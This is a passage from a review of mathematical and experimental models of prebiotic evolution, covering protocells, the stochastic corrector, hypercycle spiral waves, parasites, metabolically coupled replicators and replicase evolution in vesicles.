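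*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the same balance in terms of relatedness, r, which measures how much more alike genes are within a protocell than across the whole population. A protocell is a simple forerunner of a cell, such as a vesicle with genes in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intensity of competition within protocells settles at 1 − r. If each protocell starts with k genes taken at random, r is about 1/k, so the intensity is 0 for a single founder, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. Lasting compartments therefore answer Maynard Smith's objection that groups must persist, but they still work largely by keeping relatedness high.

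*A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes* (Cooney, Rossine and colleagues, 2021) models the limit of very large groups. Protocells contain fast genes, slow genes or both, and the share of slow genes, x, adds an amount proportional to x(1 − ηx) to a protocell's reproduction rate. With η = 0, a protocell reproduces fastest when it has only slow genes. With η = 1, it reproduces fastest with equal numbers of each, and a protocell with only slow genes does no better than one with only fast genes.

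In that last case, the fast gene takes over no matter how strongly the protocells compete. Chance plays no part in such large groups, and every mixture shifts steadily towards the fast gene. Protocells that start with almost no fast genes take the longest to shift, so in the long run the population descends from them. But when both genes are equally necessary, these protocells hardly reproduce better than those the fast gene has already taken over.

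Very small groups have the opposite problem of losing a necessary type by chance. If a type has c copies just before division, a given daughter gets none of them with probability (1/2)^c, which is 1 in 16 for four copies and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. The risk also grows with the number of types. With four copies of each, a daughter lacks at least one type 12 per cent of the time if there are two types and 48 per cent if there are ten.

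*Horizontal transfer between loose compartments stabilizes replication of fragmented ribozymes* simulates cells containing two kinds of RNA fragment that join to form a ribozyme. A cell with only one kind can't grow. Dividing cells kept both kinds only within strict limits on their size and number, and some exchange of fragments between cells made the system more stable. This conflicts with the stochastic corrector model's assumption that migration is negligible. Exchange can replace a lost fragment type, but it also lets parasites enter.

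### How many genes a compartment can keep

Grey, Hutson and Szathmáry re-examined the stochastic corrector in 1995, but their cells still contained only two genes. In 2002, Zintzaras and colleagues compared it with hypercycles in compartments. Szilágyi and colleagues report that both systems preserved their information. Independent genes withstood higher rates of harmful mutation and accumulated fewer mutants, but the hypercycles reached a higher average fitness. This comparison also involved very few genes, which probably favoured the hypercycles, because a shortcut mutant can create a shorter ring from a larger one but not from a ring of two.

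Hubai and Kun asked in 2016 how far the number of genes could rise. They simulated 1,000 cells whose genes were ribozymes, each essential to the cell's metabolism. At each step they chose a cell at random, favoring those with a more active metabolism, and copied one of its ribozymes. Activity rose with the number of ribozymes and was highest when all types were equally common. A full cell divided its ribozymes at random between two daughters, one of which replaced another cell, so the total stayed at 1,000.

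About 100 genes could coexist if a cell had about 10,000 ribozymes. More generally, the number of genes that could coexist was close to the square root of the number of ribozymes, so a cell with twice as many genes needs about four times as many ribozymes. When cells divided at 2,160 ribozymes, all were viable with fewer than 18 genes and none with more than 45. Hubai and Kun call this limit on the number of genes the second error threshold, because it would exist even if copying were perfect.

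Having 100 copies of each gene is more than chance loss at division alone would require. By the formula for that loss, 100 genes with only 20 copies each at division would leave about one daughter in 10,000 incomplete. The extra copies are needed because chance also acts while a cell grows. Each new copy comes from a randomly chosen molecule, so the numbers of the different genes become more unequal from one generation to the next, and the rare ones are then at risk of being lost when the cell divides.

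The estimate of 100 also holds only if the genes copy at almost the same rate. When one gene copied faster and all the others were 10 per cent slower, coexistence had already failed at 12 genes. A single gene 10 per cent slower than the rest did much less harm, because only that gene was at risk of being lost. With differences of one per cent, cells could keep about 100 genes. Unequal rates also bring back the disadvantage of large groups. With two genes and a 10 per cent difference, the best average size was about 80 molecules per cell, and above about 100 the mixture became less even.

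Hubai and Kun estimate that a simple cell run by ribozymes would need between 60 and 88 genes, so 100 would be enough. This is far more than the three that Niesert and colleagues allowed their packages, but their model included lethal mutants and parasites, while Hubai and Kun left out mutation altogether. Parasites would fill part of each cell without contributing to its metabolism, so more daughters would lack an essential gene. However, cells with more parasites would also grow more slowly and leave fewer descendants, and Hubai and Kun did not test which effect is stronger. Their result is therefore evidence that 100 genes can be ecologically stable, but fewer could probably survive continual mutation.

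A large set of genes may also be hard to assemble in the first place. In *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off*, stochastic corrector simulations that began with a random pool of replicators sustained three to five types. Larger sets persisted only if the first vesicles took their contents from a community that had already evolved on a mineral surface.

### Group size against the number of groups

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak derived a simple rule for dividing groups in 2006. In their model a cooperator pays a cost c to give another member of its group a benefit b. Members with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and their offspring stay in the group. A group that reaches its maximum size, n, sometimes splits in two, and one of the m groups in the population then dies to make room. If selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation has the advantage when

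b/c > 1 + n/m

The benefit must be more than 1.1 times the cost with 100 groups of at most 10 members, more than twice the cost with 10 groups of at most 10, and more than 11 times the cost with 10 groups of at most 100. Cooperators have the advantage if a single cooperator is more likely to take over the whole population than a single neutral mutant would be. Without mutation, one type always takes over in the end, so the rule is about which type excludes the other.

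Because splits are rare, most groups consist of a single type by the time they split. A new cooperator first has to take over its group by luck, despite the free riders' advantage within the group, and this is harder in a large group. Groups of cooperators then grow faster and split more often than groups of free riders. The more groups there are, the more this advantage matters relative to luck.

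The rule also shows that help can evolve with a much smaller benefit when groups last. In Mariano and Fontanari's temporary groups of ten, an enzyme's benefit has to be more than ten times what a replicator loses by providing it. In 100 lasting groups of the same size, a benefit of more than 1.1 times that loss is enough.

However, the dying group can be anywhere in the population. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds that the benefit of group selection cancels out if groups compete only with their neighbours. The neighbours of a cooperative group are often its own offspring and just as cooperative, so when it splits, it tends to displace groups like itself.

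Mutation also harms cooperators. In *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, replicators differ in how much they help their group, and mutation keeps changing the amount. Larger groups and higher mutation rates both shift the balance towards selection within groups, which favours cheating. A group small enough to control parasites at one mutation rate may therefore be too large at a higher one.

### Chromosomes as a remedy

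Joining several genes into one chromosome helps with both dangers. Copying a chromosome copies each of its genes once, so no gene on it can outgrow the others, and x₁/x₂ in the model stays at 1 however large the vesicle is. A daughter that gets even one chromosome also has the complete set of genes. When a vesicle with four copies of each of ten genes divides, 48 per cent of daughters are incomplete if the genes are separate, but only 6 per cent are if the genes are joined in four chromosomes. According to Cooney and colleagues, Wilfried Gabriel calculated that linking genes protects a cell more efficiently than keeping more copies of each separate gene.

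A chromosome takes longer to copy than a single gene, so separate genes have the advantage within a cell. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry tested whether this would prevent chromosomes from spreading. In their 1993 version of the stochastic corrector model, a two-gene chromosome replicated half as fast as separate genes. It could still spread, because cells with chromosomes lost essential genes less often.

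That advantage applies when copies are few. Cooney and colleagues found another advantage in very large groups, where chance loss is negligible. They added a chromosome made of one fast and one slow gene to their model. A protocell full of these chromosomes always has equal numbers of the two genes, so it reproduces well even when a protocell with only slow genes would not. Selection among protocells could then preserve both genes in cases where the separate fast gene would otherwise displace the slow one.

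Linking genes into a chromosome doesn't remove parasites outside the chromosome, and these may copy much faster because they are shorter. Linking also brings back Eigen's paradox, since a chromosome with 60 genes is far too long to maintain when copying is only 99 per cent accurate. Hubai and Kun therefore see separate genes in compartments as an interim stage. Cells with separate genes could gradually acquire more genes and better copying enzymes, until copying was accurate enough for a chromosome.

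### Koonin's account of replicators and protocells

Most of these models start with replicators and put them into compartments. Koonin instead argues that protocells with a simple metabolism must have existed before replicators, because replicators need a steady supply of energy and building blocks. These protocells grew and divided but had no genes. The first replicators probably arose inside them as parasites that used up their resources. Some later became useful, for instance by catalysing reactions that helped the protocell to reproduce.

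Koonin draws on simulations by Babajanyan and colleagues (2023), in which protocells with replicators compete against empty ones. Some replicators carry their own copying machinery and help the protocell, while parasites use that machinery without helping the protocell or the other replicators. To win, protocells with replicators must, among other conditions, use resources efficiently enough to both reproduce and copy the replicators.

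Copying also has to be matched to division. If replicators copy many times per division, they use up what the protocell needs to reproduce, and empty protocells win, even against those with some useful replicators. If each replicator copies once per division, protocells with replicators take over, and in the end the useful replicators exclude the others instead of coexisting with them. But this result assumes that copying and division are already coupled, which is a large part of what an early protocell would have had to achieve.

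Division must also be random. Suppose a protocell has two copies of a parasite when it divides. If each copy goes to either daughter at random, half the time one daughter gets both and the other gets none. If division is symmetrical, each daughter gets one copy, and no descendant ever gets rid of the parasite. In the simulations with symmetrical division, parasites took over and the protocells with replicators died out.

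The simulations also suggest a reason for chromosomes unrelated to chance loss. A useful replicator that relies on another for copying can persist only while the other is present. If the other is a burden on the protocell, selection favours protocells without it, and these then lose the useful replicator too. Koonin concludes that every early replicator had to carry its own copying machinery. This was wasteful, so selection would have favoured joining replicators and keeping a single copy of the machinery.

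Once a cell has only one or a few chromosomes, random division may leave a daughter with none, so selection favours symmetrical division. Symmetrical division also passes on any parasite that copies itself separately from the chromosome. Koonin therefore expects defences that recognise and attack parasites to have evolved together with symmetrical division. Such defences are abundant in bacteria today.

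## The hypercycle in space: spiral waves and the dispute over them (from 1991)

Molecules that stick to a mineral surface and drift along it slowly can stay near their neighbours without a membrane. Each one meets only the few molecules around it, so a parasite can exploit only the helpers nearby. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg, theoretical biologists at Utrecht University, simulated hypercycles under these conditions. Those with many members formed rotating spirals, which could expel parasites that would have destroyed a well-mixed hypercycle.

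### The automaton

Their model was a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that can each be in one of a few states. At each step, the computer applies a rule that sets each square's next state from its present state and those of the squares around it.

In Boerlijst and Hogeweg's automaton, each square is empty or holds one molecule of one member of the ring. In each step, a molecule may decay and leave its square empty. The molecules next to an empty square then compete to put a copy into it. A molecule is much more likely to succeed if the previous member of the ring, its helper, is also close to the empty square. Molecules also diffuse by moving at random into nearby squares. Nothing flows out of the system, so the shortage of empty squares limits the number of molecules, as the outflow Φ does in the well-mixed equations.

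In *How fast do structures emerge in hypercycle-systems?*, Altmeyer, Wilke and Martinetz give typical values for a ring of six. In their version, a molecule decays with probability 0.1 per step. It copies itself into an empty neighbouring square with probability 0.05 without help and up to 0.9 with it. They scattered molecules at random over the grid, and the rough layout of the final pattern was visible after about 120 steps. The pattern then changed only slowly up to step 9,000.

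### Why large rings form spirals

In a well-mixed ring of five or more members, a surplus of one member passes to the next and travels round the ring indefinitely. On a surface, different places are at different stages of this cycle. Member 2 multiplies fastest along its border with member 1, so a band of member 2 advances into the area occupied by member 1. A band of member 3 follows it, and so on round the ring. Around a point where all the members meet, the bands rotate and their outer parts trail behind, forming spiral arms.

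In Boerlijst and Hogeweg's equations (*Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*, 1995), any ring of five or more members forms such spirals if help is the dominant interaction. Each spiral band has a steep front, where help speeds up copying, and a long tail, where molecules decay. However, five is a borderline case. Hogeweg's course slides, *Prebiotic evolution* (2025), describe irregular waves for four members and stable spirals only for more than five.

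In large well-mixed rings, members periodically become so rare that chance can eliminate them. The spirals also prevent this, because a member that is rare in one place is common nearby, so its total number never falls so low.

### A parasite at the edge and at the centre

Suppose that member 1 helps both member 2 and a parasite, and that the parasite is the better template. If the parasite appears in one of the spiral's arms, it begins to replace member 2 there. But it multiplies quickly only next to member 1, whose band is moving away from the centre, so the parasite's descendants follow that band outwards. Member 3, on their inner side, does not help them, and the centre keeps producing new bands without parasites. The parasite's descendants eventually reach the edge of the spiral, where its waves collide with those of the next spiral. They decay there because there is no new territory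 of member 1 to move into.

In the long run, every molecule in a spiral descends from molecules at its centre, so a replicator's position can matter more than its copying rate. Kim and Jeong (2004), in *Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information*, showed this with two equally good versions of one member. The version slightly further from the centre could not invade, and the waves carried it out of the spiral. The two versions coexisted only in separate spirals.

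A parasite that starts exactly at the centre benefits from the same effect. It spreads through the spiral and kills it, and neighbouring spirals then grow into the space. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, this either destroys the parasite or encloses it in a "cyst" from which it does not spread. So the spirals exclude most parasites and coexist with a few, but only if other spirals can take over the space.

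Readers can watch this in an interactive version of the model on the website Complexity Explorables. With three members, which form patches instead of spirals, parasites invade the patches until everything dies. With six or nine members, the parasites usually fail. Boerlijst and Hogeweg found that a parasite can fail even if it gets more help than any member of the ring.

### Selection among spirals

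Where two spirals meet, their waves cancel each other out. Suppose that spiral A produces a wave every 100 steps and spiral B every 110, and that all waves travel at the same speed. Each new wave from A sets out a little earlier relative to its counterpart from B, so it gets a little further before the two collide. The border moves towards B at a speed of

c·(110 − 100)/(110 + 100) = c/21

where c is the speed of the waves. If the waves cover half a square per step and the centre of B is 50 squares from the border, A's waves reach it after about 2,100 steps. A then takes over B's territory.

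This formula does not include the size of the two territories, so a single faster spiral can displace many slower ones. In a well-mixed solution, by contrast, a better ring loses if it starts out rare. Hogeweg therefore lists the end of "once only selection" among the effects of space. Szilágyi and colleagues disagree, at least for a new ring that shares no members with the established one. They say such a ring still can't invade. In Kim and Jeong's simulations, a ring of five and a ring of six with no shared members did not displace each other, but they did coexist, which such rings cannot do in a well-mixed solution.

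Competition among spirals can favour traits that harm the molecules that have them. One of Boerlijst and Hogeweg's examples is early death. In a well-mixed solution, a mutant that decays sooner but copies no faster always loses. But in a spiral, early decay empties squares so that the next band can follow sooner, which makes the spiral rotate faster. If the mutation becomes established at the centre, the whole spiral inherits it and then displaces slower spirals.

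Hogeweg reports that selection among spirals also favours giving help. This partly answers Maynard Smith's objection that a more helpful mutant gains no advantage over its competitors. On a surface, the benefit goes mainly to the mutant's own spiral, so the mutant's descendants share in it more than distant competitors do. But this selection also pushes the system dangerously towards the point at which orderly spirals break up.

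### The same ring in differential equations

In 1994 Mikael Cronhjort and Clas Blomberg tested the result in a partial differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes in both time and space. They tracked concentrations at each point on the surface instead of single molecules. Boerlijst and Hogeweg's 1995 paper and Kim and Jeong's use equations of this type. In their simplest form, the concentration of member i changes as

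∂x_i/∂t = x_i·(r + k·x_{i−1})·(1 − S) − d·x_i + D∇²x_i

Here r is the rate of unaided copying, k the strength of help, d the decay rate and S the total concentration of all members, so 1 − S is the share of space still free. The last term describes diffusion, which moves molecules from where they are common to where they are rare, at a speed set by D.

According to Szilágyi and colleagues, spirals form less readily in the equations than in the automaton, and parasites can destroy them. Cronhjort and Blomberg found that the system sometimes survived when its members gathered in separate clusters. Clusters can protect a hypercycle in the same way as compartments, because a parasite that ruins one cluster has to cross empty space to reach the next.

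One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two kinds of model treat very small numbers differently. In the automaton, a square either contains a parasite or does not. In the equations, diffusion spreads parasites over the whole surface at once, so even a spiral's centre soon contains a tiny concentration, perhaps a billionth of a molecule. If conditions there favour the parasite, this fraction grows, even though a real parasite would never have arrived.

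Kim and Jeong's simulations support this explanation. They used equations but treated a replicator as extinct wherever its concentration fell below about 0.001, and their spirals expelled parasites. In one run with a ring of six, the parasite received 6 per cent more help than the true members and was present before any spirals formed. A few centres escaped infection, and their waves drove the parasite out. When Kim and Jeong instead let the spirals form and then filled half of the surface with parasites, the spirals drove them out under a wider range of conditions. In both cases, a parasite that received enough help, or diffused at a suitable rate, still won. Kim and Jeong did not repeat the runs without the cut-off, so they did not show that it was the reason the spirals expelled parasites.

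Equations are accurate where even a small patch holds very many molecules, but not at the leading edge of an invasion, where there may be only one or two. The automaton tracks these individual molecules but makes other simplifications, such as a regular grid. Hogeweg and Takeuchi, in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution*, prefer automata for studying evolution because each molecule can be a different mutant.

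### When helping has a cost

In both kinds of model so far, helping costs the helper nothing. A real ribozyme can't be copied while it helps, and it may not recover its function afterwards. Boerlijst and Hogeweg's 1995 equations represent this cost as suppression, by which each member destroys some of its own helper at a rate s. Help outweighs suppression if

k·d > s·r

With their standard values of k = 0.5, d = 0.05 and r = 0.1, this holds as long as s is below 0.25, which is half the strength of help.

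Above that limit, rings with an odd number of members still form spirals, but rings with an even number break up. In a ring of six, for example, members 1, 3 and 5 take over some patches and members 2, 4 and 6 take over the others. One kind of patch slowly displaces the other, and the ring loses half its members. If an odd ring and an even ring share some members, the even ring's patches usually beat the odd ring's spirals. Szilágyi and colleagues say inhibition can strengthen spirals against parasites, but in these simulations a large amount of it destroyed the ring.

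### Three dimensions and gradients

Spiral waves form on a surface. Their counterpart in a volume of water is the scroll wave, which resembles a stack of spirals whose centres form a line. If the line closes on itself, it makes a scroll ring. Nyberg and Cronhjort (1996) concluded in *3D hypercycles have no stable spatial structure* that these rings don't last.

Altmeyer and colleagues did obtain a lasting three-dimensional pattern in an automaton. They placed a flat spiral at the bottom of an otherwise empty block. It grew upwards into a rotating screw and, once the space was full, rearranged itself into a stable cone. Their starting point may explain why the pattern lasted, because a line of spiral centres that runs from the bottom of the block to the top can't shrink to nothing as a closed ring can. But they chose this starting point because a random one gave patterns too complex to follow,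 and they did not test whether the cone resists parasites. The evidence that spirals protect a hypercycle therefore applies to surfaces and not to open water.

In *Spatial gradients enhance persistence of hypercycles*, Hogeweg and Boerlijst (1995) replied to the results from differential equations with their own equations. They made the decay rate vary from place to place, as it might on a surface that is warmer at one end. Spirals drifted towards the region where they rotated fastest. When the decay rate varied with distance from a central point, one spiral settled in the region of fastest rotation. If the difference in decay rates was large enough, the outer parts of this spiral kept breaking up and forming new centres. The system persisted in this state even against strong parasites.

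A uniform surface has no constant supply of new spiral centres, so any centre that a parasite destroys is hard to replace. The reply therefore shows that spirals can protect a hypercycle in differential-equation models too, but only on surfaces with a suitable gradient.

### Spirals under continual mutation

In their 1991 simulations, Boerlijst and Hogeweg tested invasions by letting the spirals settle, introducing one kind of mutant and recording what happened to it. This method establishes ecological stability. Hogeweg and Takeuchi later let mutation continue throughout, on a grid of 200 by 200 squares, and the spirals did not last.

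In their automaton, each molecule has a 0.15 probability of decaying per step, so keeping a nearly full grid full takes up to 6,000 new copies per step. Even at the lowest mutation rate they tested, 0.0002 per copy, about one mutant appears per step. If the grid has ten spirals, each with a centre of 20 squares, one square in 200 belongs to a centre. On these assumptions, a new mutant would appear in a centre about every 170 steps, and the simulations ran for far longer than that.

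Rings of six still expelled parasites quickly at first. But over time the spirals lost their centres one by one, and new centres rarely formed. Eventually only one spiral was left, with no neighbour to take over its space if it failed. In some runs a parasite got into its centre. More often, mutations gradually changed how strongly the members helped one another until the centre became unstable. In both cases everything died, so the spirals had only delayed the collapse.

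Rings of three to five died quickly, but rings of two did surprisingly well. Sardanyés and Solé found that a well-mixed ring of two can coexist with a parasite only in a structurally unstable state, one that the slightest change in the rates ends. On Hogeweg and Takeuchi's grid, without mutation, a ring of two coexisted indefinitely with a strong parasite. The parasite won locally, but only the ring could spread into empty space.

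With mutation, the ring of two even drove the parasite out. When member 1 helped the parasite, member 2 and the parasite both evolved to receive more help, but member 1 did not, so it became relatively scarce. Patches with little of member 1 were harder for the parasite to invade, and they displaced patches with more of it. But this made the ring vulnerable to new parasites that exploited member 2. When Hogeweg and Takeuchi kept adding parasites of both members, the system usually died out. It could last, with large oscillations, if the new parasites were mild and the mutation rate was high.

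Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler (2004), in *Evolving Towards the Hypercycle*, reached a more favourable conclusion with evolving RNA sequences. Each square of their grid could hold a 56-letter sequence, and a program calculated how it would fold. They had chosen eight target shapes, one for each member of the ring, and a sequence counted as the member whose shape it most resembled. Sequences that matched their target more closely lasted longer and helped more. Populations that started with 300 random sequences usually evolved towards the targets and formed spirals. Those that started with fewer than 100 almost always died out or shrank to one type.

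Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler then added a target shape for a parasite. The parasite coexisted with the ring during an early period of disorder, but then it died out and spirals formed. Mutation kept producing new parasites, but these began as poor matches and disappeared before they could improve. They concluded that hypercycles in space are "evolutionarily very stable".

Two features of the model limit this conclusion. First, the help a sequence received depended on the quality of its helper, not its own shape, so a parasite never got more help than the true member it competed with. Second, copying was very accurate, with 3.5 errors per 10,000 letters, about the same as the protein enzyme of the virus Qβ. About 98 per cent of copies were perfect, compared with 57 per cent for sequences of the same length at an error rate of one per cent per letter. The simulations show that a ring on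 a surface can suppress new parasites when copying is accurate, but early replicators would have had to survive with much less accurate copying and stronger parasites.

### Shortcut mutants and the verdict of 2017

Spirals give less protection against shortcut mutants, which skip a member and create a shorter ring. According to Hogeweg's slides, a shortcut from five members to four fails, but one from seven to six succeeds. This suggests that a ring shrinks only while the shorter ring can still form good spirals. But a mutant can also skip several members at once. In some of Kim and Jeong's simulations, a ring of two or three members spread as a motionless patch and displaced the spirals around it. Such a patch can't expel parasites, and in one case they weakened it so much that a long ring displaced it.

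Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler also tested a shortcut. The long ring expelled it in most runs, and only a few runs ended with the shorter ring. But the shortcut mutants, like the parasites, had to evolve towards a target shape of their own, and they lost their progress each time they were expelled. In a real ring, a single mutation in a good member might be enough to redirect its help.

Szilágyi and colleagues gave most weight to the shortcuts. They accepted that space helps against ordinary parasites but argued that a shortcut can spread and leave a ring too short to keep parasites out. They concluded that "it is time to put this model to rest". Hogeweg, who helped to discover the spirals, also concludes that hypercycles do not solve the error-threshold problem, even in space. She thinks the reason is that spirals, unlike cells, do not replicate, so nothing replaces them once they are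 destroyed. She does not accept the results from differential equations as the reason.

The two arguments are independent, and both concern evolutionary stability. Spirals can exclude a given parasite, but there is much weaker evidence that they could do so indefinitely while mutation alters every member of the ring.

### Engineered bacteria

In *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial hypercycles and their parasites*, Amor, Montañez and colleagues (2017) built a two-member hypercycle from two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain can't make the amino acid isoleucine but leaks another, leucine. The other can't make leucine but leaks isoleucine. In a liquid without either amino acid, neither strain grew alone, but the two grew together. Each strain helps the other reproduce by feeding it instead of copying it.

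The parasite was a third strain that used the leaked isoleucine but supplied neither amino acid. In well-mixed liquid, it restricted the growth of the cooperating strains. Amor and colleagues later say that it killed the hypercycle in liquid, but the results they report do not show this.

On a plate of agar, a firm gel, the bacteria spread outwards from where the experimenters placed them. If either cooperator was missing, nothing grew. With all three strains present, the parasite colonised a lot of space at first but then fell behind, and eventually remained at the colony's edge in only a few places. A patch of parasites separates the two cooperators, so less of each amino acid reaches the strain that needs it, and growth there slows. Nearby, where the cooperators touch, the colony advances faster and closes in front of the parasite. In computer simulations of the colony, this happened even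 when the parasite grew 10 per cent faster than the cooperators.

This mechanism does not involve spirals, which a two-member ring does not form. It excludes the parasite only from the advancing edge, because the cells left behind stop growing but stay in place. The three strains were fixed from the start, so the experiment tests ecological stability in a colony that still has room to expand.

The protection also depended on how much the cooperators needed each other. When the experimenters added plenty of both amino acids, the cooperators became competitors and separated into wide single-strain patches. A moderate amount slowed the colony's advance. Simulations suggest that the cells used up the added supply, grew into patches too wide for the strains to feed each other across the border, and then stalled.

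Finally, Amor and colleagues added a lethal dose of the antibiotic ampicillin to the agar. The parasite strain carried a gene for an enzyme that breaks down ampicillin outside the cell, so it now protected the other two while they fed it. All three strains advanced together, and the former parasite's share of the edge stayed roughly constant.

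## Cooperators on surfaces, and travelling waves compared with vesicles (2000–2017)

The engineered bacteria helped each other by exchanging food. In 2000, Tamás Czárán and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a similar arrangement for early RNA in *Coexistence of Replicators in Prebiotic Evolution*. In their metabolically coupled replicator system, several types of RNA sit on a mineral surface, and each type catalyses one reaction in a shared metabolism that makes the building blocks they all need for copying. Because every type draws on the same product, the types don't form a ring that a shortcut mutant could shorten.

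### How a shared metabolism survives on a surface

Sharing a product does not stop the types from competing. Scheuring, Czárán and colleagues, in *Spatial Models of Prebiotic Evolution*, describe the well-mixed system with

dx_i/dt = x_i·(k_i·M − Φ)

M = (x₁·x₂· … ·x_n)^(1/n)

Here k_i is the copying rate of type i, and Φ is the usual outflow. M, the output of the metabolism, is the geometric mean of the n concentrations. It is highest when all types are equally common and zero when any of them is missing. For any two types, as inside a vesicle of the stochastic corrector model, the faster one steadily gains on the slower:

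d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = (k₁ − k₂)·M

But a well-mixed solution has no divisions to correct this. If type 1 replicates faster, type 2 disappears, M falls to zero, and type 1 dies out too.

On a surface, building blocks drift only a short way before they detach and are lost, so a molecule can multiply only if all the necessary types are nearby. Könnyű, Czárán and Szathmáry (2008), in *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system*, simulated this on a grid of 300 by 300 squares. As in the spiral automaton, neighbouring molecules compete to fill each empty square. A molecule's relative chance of filling the square is its copying rate multiplied by the geometric mean of the numbers of each type in its "metabolic neighbourhood", for example the block of nine squares centred on it. With three types, the geometric mean is 2.9 for a block that holds 4, 3 and 2 copies, 1.9 for one that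 holds 7, 1 and 1, and zero for one that holds 8, 1 and 0.

This rule favours rare types. Suppose that type A occupies 1 per cent of the squares and types B and C occupy 40 per cent each, all scattered at random. A molecule of A then has a 97 per cent chance of finding both other types among its eight neighbours, while a molecule of B has only a 7.5 per cent chance of finding both A and C. Even if B copies three times as fast, A multiplies faster while it is this rare. If the neighbourhood were 25 squares wide, 99.8 per cent of B molecules would have an A within reach, and the fastest type would take over again.

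A parasite uses the building blocks but doesn't help to make them, so it needs every type of cooperator nearby. A cooperator needs only the other types, because it supplies one itself. If three types of cooperator occupy 20 per cent of the squares each, a parasite has all the types it needs nearby 55 per cent of the time, and a cooperator 68 per cent. If parasites reduce the cooperators to 10 per cent each, the figures fall to 15 and 31 per cent. A parasite that copies one and a half times as fast as the cooperators would therefore increase relative to them in the first case and decline in the second. Where parasites become common, they starve, and cooperators from nearby can move into the space they leave, so the two coexist.

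Könnyű and Czárán (2013), in *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability*, varied the conditions systematically. They started with four cooperating types whose copying rates were 3, 5, 7 and 9, then replaced the fastest with a parasite that copied at the same rate. The parasite never destroyed a system that could otherwise survive. With very small metabolic neighbourhoods it died out, even though it copied faster than any remaining cooperator. Without parasites, up to 13 cooperating types could coexist under the best conditions. That is more than the six or so expected of a hypercycle, but far fewer than the 100 genes that Hubai and Kun's large vesicles could keep.

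Surprisingly, moving the molecules faster usually helped the cooperators, except when they were so sparse that movement separated them. Scheuring and colleagues explain that the well-mixed equations fail because every molecule interacts with all the others at once, not because the molecules move. A molecule on the grid has only a few neighbours at any moment, however often they change. With fast movement, these neighbourhoods resemble Wilson's randomly formed trait groups, in which metabolic cooperators can spread because they benefit from the building blocks they help to make.

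Several assumptions make survival easier. The building blocks must stay close to where they were made, and every parasite must depend on all the cooperators. Könnyű and Czárán also left out copying errors, so their result concerns ecological stability, though they refer to other simulations in which cooperators became more efficient through mutation. In the simulations of 2008, only the parasites could mutate. Parasites that became too harmful destroyed the metabolism around them and ran out of building blocks, but a cooperator could not evolve to catalyse its own reaction less and be copied faster.

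### Limited dispersal and the replicase

A replicase differs from a metabolic cooperator because it can't copy itself. It gains from its work only if the molecules it copies are relatives that will copy it or its descendants in return. In Wilson's terms, copying others reduces its own number of offspring, so random grouping is not enough to sustain it.

*In silico simulations reveal that replicators with limited dispersal evolve* (Szabo, Scheuring and colleagues, 2002) describes simulations of replicases whose copies stayed near their templates. The replicases evolved to copy faster and more accurately. According to Scheuring and colleagues, they became better templates at the same time, which was possible only on a surface that restricted their movement. Könnyű and colleagues add that the population collapsed when diffusion was fast. Limited dispersal thus offers a gradual way out of Eigen's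 paradox, since accuracy and length can increase together as long as it keeps relatives together throughout.

Könnyű and colleagues found that a shared metabolism relaxes this requirement. They let parasites of the metabolic system gain some ability to copy others, but this ability made the parasites themselves replicate more slowly. When the trade-off was strict, the parasites only evolved to replicate faster. When it was looser, they first became faster and then evolved into useful replicases, even with rapid diffusion. A replicase that speeds up the copying of its neighbours is more likely to have all the metabolic types around it, so it gets more building blocks.

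### The same replicase and parasite in two structures

These models differ from the stochastic corrector model in their chemistry as well as their structure, so either could explain a difference in outcome. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, therefore simulated the same replicase and parasite on an open surface and inside vesicles.

Write R for the replicase and P for the parasite. A replicase binds another molecule and, if there is free space beside them, copies it:

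R + R ⇌ RR, then RR + space → 3R

R + P ⇌ RP, then RP + space → R + 2P

Either pair may also separate before any copying happens. All molecules decay at the same rate. Since replicases can't serve as templates while they are copying other molecules, parasites have an advantage even if they are no better as templates than replicases are.

The parasites have two traits that can mutate. The first, k, is how strongly they bind the replicase. Takeuchi and Hogeweg let a parasite bind at rate k and detach at rate 1 − k, so a parasite that binds faster also stays attached longer. The second, l, is the fraction of time a parasite spends folded. A folded parasite can't serve as a template, which reduces its overall binding rate to k(1 − l).

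In a well-mixed solution, the replicase can coexist with one parasite of fixed strength, as long as the parasite is folded often enough. But a mutant that binds more strongly or folds less displaces that parasite, and a still stronger one then displaces the mutant. Eventually the parasites occupy the replicases for so much of the time that both go extinct. The well-mixed system is therefore ecologically stable against some parasites but not evolutionarily stable.

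While mutation continued, both the surface and the vesicles prevented this, and the replicase and the parasites coexisted. In both structures, local groups with harmful parasites left fewer new groups than those with mild parasites, so selection among groups limited the damage. However, surface groups and vesicles reproduce and die differently.

### How vesicles age

Each vesicle grows as its contents multiply, then divides when it passes a set size. Molecules can't cross the membrane. Diffusion inside is fast enough to prevent any spatial pattern, so each vesicle is well mixed.

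The parasites in a vesicle become more harmful over time, for the same reason that they do in a test tube. Takeuchi and Hogeweg compare this to ageing. The change takes about as long as a vesicle's life, so even a vesicle that starts with mild parasites will probably have harmful ones before it dies. Takeuchi and Hogeweg traced the ancestry of the living vesicles and found that all of them came from vesicles whose parasites had still been mild.

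As in the stochastic corrector model, selection acts on chance differences between vesicles, but here the parasites also cause the vesicle deaths that selection requires. In Hogeweg and Takeuchi's earlier vesicle model, each replicator copied itself, vesicles rarely died, and selection among them worked only if the modellers set a high enough death rate. With a replicase and parasites, the most heavily infected vesicles died without the modellers having to set a high death rate.

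Parasites in this model are less purely harmful than those in the test tube, because the model assumes that a folded parasite helps to produce membrane. A vesicle without any parasites shrinks and disappears, so no vesicle could exclude them and survive. Takeuchi and Hogeweg also let building blocks pass freely through the membrane, although a real membrane would impede them.

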